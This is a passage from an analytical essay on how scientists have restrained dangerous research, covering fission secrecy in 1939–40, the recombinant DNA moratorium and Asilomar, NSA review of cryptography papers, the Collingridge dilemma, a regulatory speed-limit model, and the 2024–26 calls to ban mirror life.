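Most of the physicists also doubted that anyone could build a bomb soon. They pictured a device containing tons of natural uranium. Bohr argued on 16 April that separating enough U-235 would take "the entire efforts of a country", and Joliot's group thought that industrial power was much closer than weapons. These views were reasonable at the time, and they made secrecy look like a certain sacrifice to avoid a remote danger. As in the unilateralist's curse, Joliot's group could decide for everyone without being reckless, because it only had to rate the danger lower than Szilárd did.

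Fermi, Bohr and the French also objected that papers circulating privately in four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

Joliot's refusal alone was enough to undo the other promises. Szilárd wanted to keep withholding results, arguing that Joliot would eventually have to agree, since the Americans could read his results while he could not read theirs. But Fermi had left the decision to George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, and Pegram judged secrecy hopeless. The commitments from Britain, the Carnegie Institution and the *Physical Review* then lapsed. Weart writes that the effort failed "after coming within an inch of success". But even a successful agreement might have gained only a few months, because German scientists had discovered fission and could probably have counted the neutrons themselves.

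### The reversal of 1940

Szilárd had been unable to stop scientists from publishing on fission, but those in France, Germany and Britain stopped after war broke out in September 1939. In the United States, which was still neutral, publication continued almost as before. When Szilárd raised secrecy with the government's uranium committee in late April 1940, the only result was an admiral's suggestion that the physicists censor themselves.

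They had already begun to do so, one paper at a time. In February Szilárd had asked the *Physical Review* to hold his own calculations for a nuclear reactor, and in late April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student working with Fermi, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had also measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few. Szilárd asked Fermi to keep the result secret. Fermi lost his temper, but this time Pegram took Szilárd's side, and Fermi agreed.

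In late May Turner sent Szilárd a new paper. Turner had worked out that neutrons in a reactor would turn U-238, the common isotope of uranium, into a new element that should undergo fission. That element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. He agreed to delay publication.

This informal approach worked only when an author or a friend noticed the danger. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson in Berkeley, who had produced neptunium, the first step towards plutonium. They had seen no connection between their work and fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested.

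Meanwhile, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had proposed a more systematic plan at the National Research Council. Journal editors sent Breit any uranium paper they were unsure about publishing, and he circulated it to a subcommittee of six and told the editor whether to publish. Weart dates the proposal to around the beginning of June, while the official account gives April. Breit promised authors that their withheld papers would eventually appear with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. The editors and leading physicists accepted the plan, and within a few weeks the subcommittee controlled all American publication on fission.

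The arrangement was voluntary. In 1940, as German troops pursued what remained of the French army, Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier, but that they were now in many respects "essentially on a war basis". The arrangement was still nominally in effect in June 1945.

American physicists held back about fourteen months after Szilárd's plan collapsed, by which time the field had grown a great deal. This counts against the claim that restraint is possible only at the start, but does not refute it. Breit needed the cooperation of editors in one country, while Szilárd had needed physicists in Paris to agree. There was also little money at stake. The Army and Navy had provided $6,000 by February 1940, and by November 1941 the government had approved projects worth only about $300,000. Most physicists soon moved into war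 work, so fewer papers reached the subcommittee over time.

The physicists withheld their results but carried on with the research. Their fear of a German bomb led them both to keep quiet and to work faster on a bomb of their own.

Silence could also reveal a weapons programme. According to the physicist Herbert York, quoted by JF Ptak Science Books, a Soviet colleague believed that the lack of any American response to a Soviet discovery had helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. The story is second-hand, but an abrupt end to publication in a busy field is easy to notice. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, notes that writers seeking lessons for AI disagree about the value of this secrecy. Grace finds limited or ambiguous benefits, while Toby Ord emphasises the success of Soviet spies.

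### What the graphite result may have cost Germany

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, which is a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi put carbon's absorption at 3.0 millibarns, low enough for a graphite reactor. (Physicists use the barn, a unit of area, to express how likely a nuclear reaction is.) In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg obtained 7.5 millibarns and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The Germans came to depend on heavy water from Norway, and Allied bombing and commando raids repeatedly disrupted the supply.

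Weart infers that if the Americans had published their figure, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed". *Piles of piles* (2020) also attributes the German decision to Bothe's error, but *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) argues that his measurement was sound and that the fault lay in his graphite, which contained impurities too slight for chemists to detect.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, make the most detailed case against the traditional story. Both sides measured how far neutrons travel through graphite and calculated the absorption from that distance. The calculation also requires a value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. Bothe and Fermi both used about 4 barns, whereas a modern simulation gives 4.93. Since the calculated absorption is inversely proportional to this value,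 both overestimated it by about a fifth. Park and colleagues corrected the wartime figures and found that the German graphite was still much worse than the American:

| Graphite | Absorption as measured, millibarns | Corrected absorption, millibarns | Impurities, as parts per million of boron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, used by Bothe | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| National Carbon, commercial grade | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
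| Speer, made from purer coke | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| National Carbon, made for the first reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

Boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, was the main problem. To separate the effect of impurities from that of carbon, Bothe burned some graphite and tested the ash, but part of the boron escapes when graphite burns. Fermi had tried the same test two weeks earlier and was equally puzzled by how little the ash absorbed. Szilárd guessed that boron was evaporating. In April 1941, Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found boron in the Siemens graphite. The German Army circulated such reports only to those it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly. The Army did know about the impurities when it reviewed the project in February 1942, but it judged purer carbon practically impossible to make.

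Park and colleagues think this judgement was correct for Germany. The Americans succeeded because they found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and then used the highest wartime priority to take over a manufacturer's production. They needed about 250 tons of graphite. Germany had no comparable coke, and its steel industry was desperately short of coke.

The number that Fermi kept secret was also not entirely new to the Germans, because Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in their project, had predicted an absorption of 3 millibarns in 1939. Park and colleagues attribute Fermi's matching result to errors in his method, and when the measurement was repeated in Chicago in 1942, the result was 4.9 millibarns. Publishing Fermi's result would have supported Heisenberg's estimate and suggested that Bothe's sample was impure, which Hanle found out within three months of Bothe's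 experiment. It might have kept the Germans interested in graphite. A Siemens manager claimed after the war that the firm could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940, but a reactor would have needed more.

A large effect on the German programme therefore looks unlikely. MIRI similarly concludes that Szilárd's efforts as a whole probably slowed the Germans in expectation but may have made little difference, because the German project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Withholding the carbon result may have mattered more in the Soviet Union and Britain. According to Weart, Soviet scientists did not seriously consider carbon at first, and the British, following the French, thought it an unlikely choice. Germany's shortage of pure coke does not show how Soviet or British scientists would have used Fermi's number.

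## What growth did to restraint in recombinant DNA and cryptography

In 1974 molecular biologists gave up some experiments altogether, whereas the fission physicists of 1940 had only withheld results. The biologists attempted this restraint just after a new technique had sharply increased the number of groups able to do the work.

### How one enzyme widened access

By 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford had joined DNA from different organisms to find out whether a virus could carry foreign genes into animal cells. Berg spliced a piece of a bacterial virus and three genes from the gut bacterium *E. coli* into the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The method took many different enzymes and considerable skill, and Berg told Grace that most people expected very few researchers ever to use it.

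The easier method relied on one enzyme, EcoRI, which cuts DNA at a particular sequence. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for much of the controversy, describes its history in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA: The End of the Beginning* (1991). A doctoral student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated EcoRI in spring 1972, and the laboratory quickly shared it with others. Janet Mertz, a student of Berg's, found that EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends, which attach to any other end cut by the same enzyme, so a researcher could now cut DNA from two organisms and let the matching ends pair up. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford discussed working together that autumn. Within a few months they had joined two pieces of bacterial DNA that carried resistance to different antibiotics and put the result into *E. coli*.

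Berg told Grace that the new method could have been a high school experiment, because suppliers sold all the reagents and nobody needed special skills. In Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), he says the technique "made it possible for anybody to do anything."

A simpler technique can widen access much faster than a field can recruit. Suppose 1,000 laboratories already work with bacteria and viruses, and 1% of them can manage a difficult new method. If a simpler method comes within reach of 30%, the number of capable groups rises from ten to 300, although nobody has joined the field. Reaching 300 by recruitment would take almost five doublings, or about ten years if the number of groups doubles every two years and nearly 70 if it doubles every 14. The numbers are only illustrative, but negotiators who assume smooth growth could be misled, because a single new enzyme might end the period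 in which the field is small enough for restraint.

Making a step easier adds risk only if that step was the obstacle. *The Biorisk Question*, by the biotechnology company Asimov, suggests asking what currently keeps people safe and whether a new technique would remove it. Asimov's researchers had engineered microbes to make benzylamine, an ingredient of a powerful rocket propellant. They judged the risk small because anyone could already buy the chemical cheaply, while turning it into an explosive takes special facilities and unpublished know-how. Researchers who assess their own work deserve some suspicion, and Berg noticed that scientists readily saw the risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. In the case of EcoRI, unlike benzylamine, technical difficulty had been the main protection.

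The newcomers were also less careful than the pioneers. Many were biochemists who had never handled dangerous microbes. They pipetted cultures by mouth and poured gallons of bacteria down the sink, which horrified experienced microbiologists. In the compliance formula, both the number of groups and the risk from each group rose.

For a while, people who held the materials had some control over who could use them. Distillations describes Berg taking repeated calls from scientists who wanted supplies for alarming experiments and who, when he asked, had not thought about the hazards. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, had a hybrid of SV40 and a respiratory virus that could reproduce on its own, and he wanted anyone who received it to agree to precautions. James Watson, the new director of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, threatened to force him to share it. The NIH then adopted Lewis's idea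 of a signed memorandum, but according to Fredrickson, a number of the researchers did not comply with it.

Members of this small community broke a signed memorandum shortly before the whole community observed an unsigned moratorium. A likely reason is that the memorandum required permanent precautions that no outsider could see, whereas the moratorium was temporary and scientists who broke it could not publish their results without revealing that they had.

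### The letter and the moratorium

Boyer described the new method at a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. The next morning, in only about half an hour, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee on the problem. They also voted, by a smaller majority, to make their request public.

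The Academy put Berg in charge. He met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974, and in July he and ten co-signatories, including Boyer, Cohen and Watson, published the Berg letter. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that those strains did not already have. The other would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They asked colleagues only to "carefully weigh" a third kind, which put animal DNA into bacteria. Grace counts all three as delayed, but the signatories asked scientists to put off only the first two. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting early in 1975.

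Many scientists disliked the request, but everyone seems to have honoured it. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped his ongoing experiments and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions. David Baltimore set aside polio studies that used the new technique. The claim that everyone complied comes from Berg and Singer, who organised the effort and had reason to be proud of it. Nobody inspected laboratories, so a secret breach could have gone unnoticed.

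If they are right that every group complied, that is mild evidence that each group's risk of breaking ranks was below 1% a year, or that far fewer than 100 groups were ready to do the forbidden experiments. With 100 groups and a 1% yearly risk for each, the chance that all of them would hold out for seven months is only about 56%. The promise of a meeting within months, which Watson had suggested partly to limit the delay, must have helped.

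### Asilomar replaced the pause with conditions

Berg invited about 150 scientists and other experts, some 90 of them American and the rest from 12 other countries. Around 140 scientists met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. A few came from companies, including Merck, General Electric and the drug maker G.D. Searle. The 16 journalists invited had agreed to file no stories until the meeting ended.

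For three days the participants struggled to agree on which experiments were dangerous. Specialists in each field suspected that the others would write rules that fell hardest on them. Two things helped them agree. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, promoted "biological containment", which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Specialists in one bacterial virus worked late that night and had designed a safer version by morning. Then, on the last evening, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained that scientists could be personally liable for accidents and that the Department of Labor might inspect their laboratories. Berg recalled that several of the scientists turned pale.

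The organisers wrote a statement overnight. They expected to lose a vote on it and had planned not to hold one, but Brenner called for a vote and the participants backed them overwhelmingly. Only four or five people raised their hands against the final version. Besides Watson, Cohen and Joshua Lederberg, Fredrickson lists Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky among the opponents, and both later said they had voted no. The count may overstate the agreement, since Cohen thought colleagues who disagreed were afraid to speak. He also objected that he could not endorse wording he had not seen.

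Other critics wanted more restraint. Lewis was the only member of the animal virus panel who wanted experiments with the viruses' DNA to wait until safer carriers existed. The panel moved towards his position the next day. In a letter, the activist group Science for the People called for a longer moratorium and for public participation in the decision. The conference did not formally discuss the letter.

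The published version, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, matched the precautions to the estimated risk:

| Risk level | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations unlikely to make an organism more harmful | No mouth pipetting, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
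| Moderate | Work that might produce a significant pathogen, including most work with animal virus DNA | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened hosts and carriers |
| High | Work that could seriously endanger staff or the public | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated waste, rigorously tested hosts and carriers |

Some experiments remained off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that might make a harmful product.

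For most other work, a laboratory could now comply by buying a safety cabinet and using a weakened bacterium. These rules suited a growing field much better than the moratorium had, because newcomers could follow them without giving up the work that had attracted them. Berg and colleagues warned that laboratories with little experience would probably take up the methods, recommended training courses, and said that scientists who developed safer hosts would share them freely.

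### Growth under the NIH guidelines

The NIH's new advisory committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the conference ended. Turning it into permanent guidelines took until June 1976, and during that time 48 biologists signed a petition complaining that a draft had substantially lowered the safety standards.

The guidelines were legally weak because they were not regulations, and the NIH could enforce them only through its contracts with the institutions it funded. At first, each institution had to sign an agreement to follow them and could lose its grants if it did not comply. But the NIH funded most of the field, and two private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, imposed the same condition. Every new grant therefore brought another group under the rules. An informal pact would have required someone to persuade each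 newcomer separately as the field grew, but the funding conditions made that unnecessary.

By February 1978 scientists had carried out more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA, according to Distillations, and by January 1980 the NIH was funding more than 1,000 projects. The first figure is for studies and the second is for grants, so we can't calculate a doubling time from them, but they show that the field had grown far beyond the size at which the compliance formula predicts unanimous restraint.

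However, the guidelines survived a violation. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA to try to treat two patients abroad without his university's approval. He lost federal funding, which warned others.

### Commerce, politics and the missing hazards

While scientists were adjusting to the guidelines, politicians began to ask for tougher rules. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted certain experiments at Harvard and MIT for three months, and later extended the halt to six. It appointed a review board of residents, including a nun and an engineer, who heard more than 100 hours of testimony. On the board's advice, the city made the NIH guidelines local law. This gave the restraint more legal force than the scientists had given it, but only after the field had begun to expand.

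Congress considered stricter measures. A resolution introduced in 1977 would have imposed fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment for breaking the guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission of 11 members, most of them not scientists, to license research facilities. By 1978 members had introduced 16 bills, but none became law.

Berg's view that Genentech ended the desire for a ban only partly fits the dates. Boyer helped found the company in 1976, and Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill in 1978. Genentech did not sell shares to the public until October 1980, after the NIH had already relaxed its guidelines twice. The company's founding and the prospect of making insulin in bacteria could therefore have helped defeat the bills, but the share sale came too late to do so.

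Scientists' lobbying and the lack of any accident probably mattered at least as much. Singer wrote in 1976 that she and her colleagues were all trying to stop any interest in legislation. In February 1978 Berg drafted a revision of his 1974 letter, which said that studies so far had found no sign of harm to people or the environment. He never published the revision, because the pressure in Congress had faded.

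A ban would have destroyed a company's value, whereas safety rules required it only to buy some equipment, so firms had reason to oppose the bills but follow the guidelines. Their good record is limited evidence of how firms behave under strict rules, however, because most had little expertise in the early years, when the rules were strictest, and the NIH loosened the rules as the industry grew.

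The NIH first substantially relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978, mainly for work with *E. coli*. Scientists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 had concluded that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut pathogen. In January 1980 the NIH moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. Distillations reports that the guidelines stopped being mandatory in 1981, but a 2010 account quoted by Grace still describes compliance as a condition of NIH funding. The 2010 account is more plausible, since the advisory committee was still meeting and revising the rules in 1990.

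Because the feared hazards did not appear, nobody knows whether the strict rules of 1976 would have lasted in a field of thousands of laboratories. The field's safety may also have been partly luck. The geneticist George Church and his colleagues later retested some of the weakened *E. coli* strains and found that they could survive by feeding on the remains of ordinary bacteria. Biological containment was less reliable than its designers had believed, but the organisms being contained were harmless.

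The guidelines also did nothing to stop a government that wanted weapons, since the NIH had no grants to withdraw in a country like the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, and one told the closing session that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. After the Soviet Union fell, it emerged that its weapons programme had used recombinant DNA techniques to engineer pathogens.

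### Cryptography: voluntary review without a shared fear

In cryptography, by contrast, almost all advanced American work until the mid-1970s took place inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, with a little at companies such as IBM. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which allows people to communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised a practical version the next year. Mathematicians could enter the field by reading published work, and they needed no special equipment.

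The first attempts at restraint were clumsy. In 1977 an NSA employee, who the agency said was acting on his own, warned a professional society that publishing cryptography research might violate arms export laws. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and lifted it after protests. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Adleman that the NSA would pay for part of his proposed research. He refused, fearing that the agency would then control what he could publish. The NSA never gained the control over cryptographers' grants that the NIH had over biologists'.

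Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, wanted an arrangement that academics could accept. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group, which brought together representatives of mathematical and computing societies and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA before publication, and the agency would suggest any changes or deletions and explain them as far as it could. An advisory committee would consider disputes, but authors would remain free to publish.

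Hellman, who had fought the NSA in public, supported the recommendation. Davida dissented. He disputed that open publication was the greater danger, arguing that restraint would damage research in mathematics and computing and that businesses and private citizens needed good cryptography to protect their information.

Some authors sent in papers for the NSA's voluntary review, but those who did not faced no penalty. The number of submissions would not show how well the scheme worked, because it leaves out everyone who ignored it. Meanwhile, researchers were organising the field without the NSA. An annual conference began in California in 1981 and a European one in 1982, and much of the new work came from researchers whom an American agency could only ask to cooperate. Voluntary review gradually fell out of use.

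By 1989, an author's or employer's agreement not to publish could do little to keep a paper private. That year the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast encryption by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher, and Xerox agreed. But copies had already gone out to reviewers. One reached John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it on the internet. As in the unilateralist's curse, one person who thought publication beneficial was enough to make the paper public.

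The biologists had warned about their own experiments and could discuss the possible accidents in detail. Most academic cryptographers did not share the NSA's fear that their papers would help foreign governments protect their messages, and the agency could say little about the damage without revealing its methods. Disagreement about the harm made each author more likely to publish anyway, so growth in the number of authors was bound to defeat the scheme sooner.

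Secrecy lasted longer inside the agencies. Between 1970 and 1974, three British government scientists at GCHQ worked out the essentials of public-key cryptography. They stayed silent, as the law required, and GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997, but outsiders found the same ideas within a few years of the scientists' work.

### Which restraints lasted

The 1974 moratorium was meant to last only while the field was small. The restraint that lasted as the field grew came from conditions attached to research funding. These conditions lasted because one agency funded most newcomers, compliance let them do the work they wanted, and officials could relax the rules when the evidence allowed. After the general rules for recombinant DNA had mostly disappeared, the committee that had advised on them narrowed its oversight to gene therapy, a newer and more sensitive part of the field that involves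 introducing new genes into patients.

The longest-lasting restraint on open cryptography was on products. American law treated strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes until 1996, and most of the remaining restrictions lasted until 2000. Large software companies sold weaker versions abroad while lobbying to change the rules. Individuals were harder to restrain. Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread overseas. In both recombinant DNA and cryptography, companies with property and customers at risk obeyed the rules, but a single person could copy an encryption program, and the underlying mathematics was by then in textbooks.

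## Acting before the danger is understood: the Collingridge dilemma and mirror life

The biologists of 1974 put off experiments whose dangers they could only guess at, and those dangers never appeared. David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at the University of Aston, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. Change gets harder because firms invest in the technology and users come to depend on it.

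Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting. According to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, he saw more promise in decisions that stay flexible or reversible, so that people can correct a mistake once they notice it. For instance, a country unsure how much electricity it will need can build small power stations one at a time, instead of a single huge one, and stop when it has enough. The article warns that this remedy may come too late. It would not work for a dangerous organism that has escaped and is multiplying, because nobody can recall it.

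The dilemma also overstates how regularly control over a technology declines as knowledge of its effects grows. The historian Thomas Hughes used the term technological momentum for the way a technology gradually becomes harder for society to shape as it grows. On this view, late change is difficult but possible. CFCs, the gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans, already supported a mature industry when scientists found that they damaged the ozone layer. Governments still agreed in 1987 to limit them and later phased them out. It helped that relatively few firms made the gases and that they could sell substitutes. This is evidence against the strict claim that restraint is possible only early, although it concerns a product rather than research.

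People can also sometimes learn about a danger early, from theory or from experiments on parts of a technology, before anyone builds the whole thing. Five years before anyone had built an atomic bomb, Frisch and Peierls calculated how little uranium one would need.

### The cost of stopping harmless work

Because early restraint means acting on weak evidence, some of the work that people give up will have been harmless.

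Suppose that a technology has a probability d of being dangerous, that it would do harm H if it is, and that it would bring benefit B if it isn't. Giving it up for good is worthwhile only if

d × H > (1 − d) × B.

If d, the probability that a technology is dangerous, is 1%, the harm must be more than 99 times as large as the benefit to justify restraint. If researchers gave up ten technologies that each had a 10% chance of being dangerous, they would on average lose nine harmless ones to avoid one dangerous one. That could be worthwhile if the dangerous one would kill millions of people, but not if it would cause only minor illness. Restraint on weak evidence is easiest to justify where the possible harm is enormous and the benefit is small or available by other means. But anyone can imagine an enormous harm, so the formula would support banning almost anything unless people also demand some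 evidence for d.

A temporary halt sacrifices fewer of a technology's benefits than giving it up for good. People may also learn more about the danger during the halt, if they can do so without the halted research.

### Speed limits and the value of keeping options open

*Technology Speed Limits*, by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), distinguishes two ways of learning about a new technology. Learning by doing means scaling the technology up and seeing what happens. Learning by waiting means observing it at a given scale over time, which can reveal side effects that take years to appear. In their model, scaling up is irreversible, so learning by doing is risky, but learning by waiting delays the benefits.

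The model has these parts:

- θ is 1 if the technology is beneficial and 0 if it is harmful. Nobody knows which at the start.
- ℓₜ is the scale of the technology at time t. It can rise or stay the same but never fall, so ℓₜ ≥ ℓₜ₋₁.
- v(θ, ℓ) is society's payoff in each period. It is zero at zero scale, rises with scale if the technology is beneficial, and falls with scale if it is harmful.
- g(v) is the payoff to the firm that controls the technology. The function g is increasing and convex, which means that the firm gives more weight to large gains, or less weight to harms, than society does.

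Society would like to choose the scales that maximise

E[Σₜ βᵗ⁻¹ v(θ, ℓₜ)],

where E is the expected value and β, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later periods. The firm instead maximises

E[Σₜ βᵗ⁻¹ (g(v(θ, ℓₜ)) − φₜ)],

where φₜ is whatever charge a regulator imposes. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, who doesn't know how the firm learns and may not know its preferences either. The regulator therefore looks for the policy with the best result in the worst case.

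Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. At each time, the regulator works out the scale Lₜ it would choose if it ran the technology itself with the information it has. It then sets φₜ to zero if ℓₜ ≤ Lₜ and to infinity otherwise. The firm can choose any scale up to this cap, which rises only as the evidence justifies it.

Their first theorem is that no other policy has a better worst case. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator cannot do better than choose the path itself, so that result is an upper limit on what any policy can guarantee. The speed limit reaches it. A firm that goes right up to the cap does what the regulator would have done. A firm that goes slower must have a reason, such as bad news that it has kept to itself, and because the firm is keener on risk than society, whatever makes the firm cautious should make society at least as cautious.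 In a single period, with V for society's expected payoff and U for the firm's,

V(slower) − V(faster) ≥ [U(slower) − U(faster)] / g′(0),

where g′(0), the slope of g just above zero, is positive. So whenever the firm gains by going slower, society does too. Most of the proof extends this comparison to several periods.

The second theorem applies when the number of possible scales is finite. Among the policies with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is then the only one that a regulator would never have reason to replace partway through, so the regulator can carry it out without committing to it in advance.

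A firm may stay below the cap even when going faster looks profitable today, because it keeps the option of stopping if bad news arrives. A small example, with invented numbers, shows what such an option is worth. Suppose that a technology has an 80% chance of being beneficial. At full scale it yields 10 in each of two periods if it is beneficial and −30 if it is harmful, and at half scale it yields half as much. People learn the truth between the two periods, either because time has passed or because they have used the technology at some scale. Ignoring discounting, the expected totals are:

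| Policy | If time reveals the truth | If only use reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Full scale at once | 4 | 4 |
| Half scale, then decide | 6 | 6 |
| No use at first, then decide | 8 | 2 |

Waiting is the best policy if people learn the answer in the meantime and the worst if they don't. Starting at half scale does fairly well either way. If people could reverse the decision, going to full scale at once would be worth 10, more than any value in the table. So where reversible options exist, Collingridge's advice to choose them can be worth more than going slowly.

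People can also use the time to reduce the danger by developing vaccines or passing laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a harmful technology can become beneficial as people find ways to manage it, and if managing it gets harder at larger scales.

The model has one firm and one regulator with the power to forbid. It leaves out rival laboratories and countries, which are the main obstacle to an agreement in a growing field. If a cap applies to only some of the capable groups, the others determine the scale of the technology.

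Koh and Sanguanmoo apply the idea to AI with some caution, writing that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments "seems premature" in hindsight because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and continued scaling has taught people a great deal. But hindsight is a poor test of a decision made under uncertainty. In the first column of the table, waiting is the right choice even though the technology is beneficial four times out of five. A fairer criticism of the letter, using their model, would be that a pause teaches little if most of the knowledge comes from scaling. A lack of harm at one scale also doesn't establish what would happen at the next, and Koh and Sanguanmoo deliberately allow for later information that changes how people interpret earlier results.

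### The warning about mirror life

A new kind of organism cannot be tried at a small scale first, because even the first living example can multiply. Limiting the speed of development therefore means banning the organism's creation unless evidence gathered without making it is reassuring enough. Biologists asked for a ban of this kind on mirror life in December 2024.

Many of life's molecules are chiral, meaning they come in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their DNA from "right-handed" units and their proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror organism would use left-handed units for its DNA and right-handed ones for its proteins. None exists, and evolution could not produce one from existing life because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once. But researchers might eventually build a mirror bacterium in a laboratory.

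In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, 38 researchers concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria. They included Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who studies the origin of life, the geneticists George Church and Craig Venter, and specialists in immunology, ecology, plant disease and biosecurity. Some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria. Most were sceptical at first that such bacteria could pose major risks, but changed their minds after studying the question. They released a technical report of about 300 pages alongside the article.

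Adamala and colleagues were concerned that immune systems might respond only weakly to a mirror bacterium, because living things recognise one another largely by the shapes of their molecules. For the same reason, the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. They could not rule out that it would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They doubted that drugs or other countermeasures could work on that scale. They also considered bacteria designed to survive only in a laboratory, but thought somebody could remove such safeguards fairly easily once any mirror bacterium existed.

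They judged the capability to be at least a decade away and to require large investments and major technical advances. Two of the signatories wrote in Think Global Health that it could take 10 to 30 years, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many of the steps are hard. Szostak said there that it was probably a long way off, but added, "If there are only a few hard parts, who knows?" Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* reports a more worrying estimate from the group of Vaughn Cooper, another signatory, that scientists could do it within a decade if they had enough money and people. The estimates differ partly because nobody knows how much effort will go into the work, and restraint itself would lengthen the time.

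Adamala and colleagues drew a line between mirror organisms and the mirror molecules that chemists already make:

| Work | What they recommended |
|---|---|
| Research that aims to create mirror bacteria | No permission and no funding |
| A complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient for a cell | Measures to prevent anyone from making it |
| Sales of certain building blocks for mirror DNA and RNA | Consideration of a monitoring system |
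| Mirror molecules for medicine and research | No new restrictions |
| Most research on synthetic cells of the ordinary kind | Continued work |
| Studies of the risk, and methods of detection | Consideration of open, international programmes that never make a mirror bacterium |

They wanted anyone who tried to make mirror bacteria to face several difficult, expensive and slow steps. This would slow diffusion and so lengthen the time for agreement in the window formula. Their recommendation applies unless compelling evidence shows that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

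Unlike Szilárd, the scientists who warned about mirror life published their reasoning and asked others to criticise it. An open warning may draw attention to a dangerous idea, but mirror life was already a known idea, and some scientists were openly working towards it.

### From the warning to policy, 2025–2026

In February 2025, fifty years after the original conference, researchers met at Asilomar to discuss mirror life. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers then signed a statement that nobody should create it unless future research "convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". In June, about the same number of scientists and ethicists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. The organisers planned further meetings in Manchester and Singapore. Signatories of the *Science* article set up a nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to continue the discussion.

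Funders began to respond as well. Hindustan Times' *‘Mirror life’* reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation ruled out funding efforts to create mirror organisms. In August 2025 John Glass, who helped make the first cell with a synthetic genome and signed the *Science* article, went further and called for laws to ensure that nobody could build mirror life.

The Dialogues Fund asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop, which took place in Washington in September 2025. Eleven of the *Science* authors sit on the fund's advisory committee, so the people who had raised the alarm helped to start the review. Even so, the National Academies' summary of the workshop, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), records varied opinions among participants about the threat and a lack of important evidence for assessing it.

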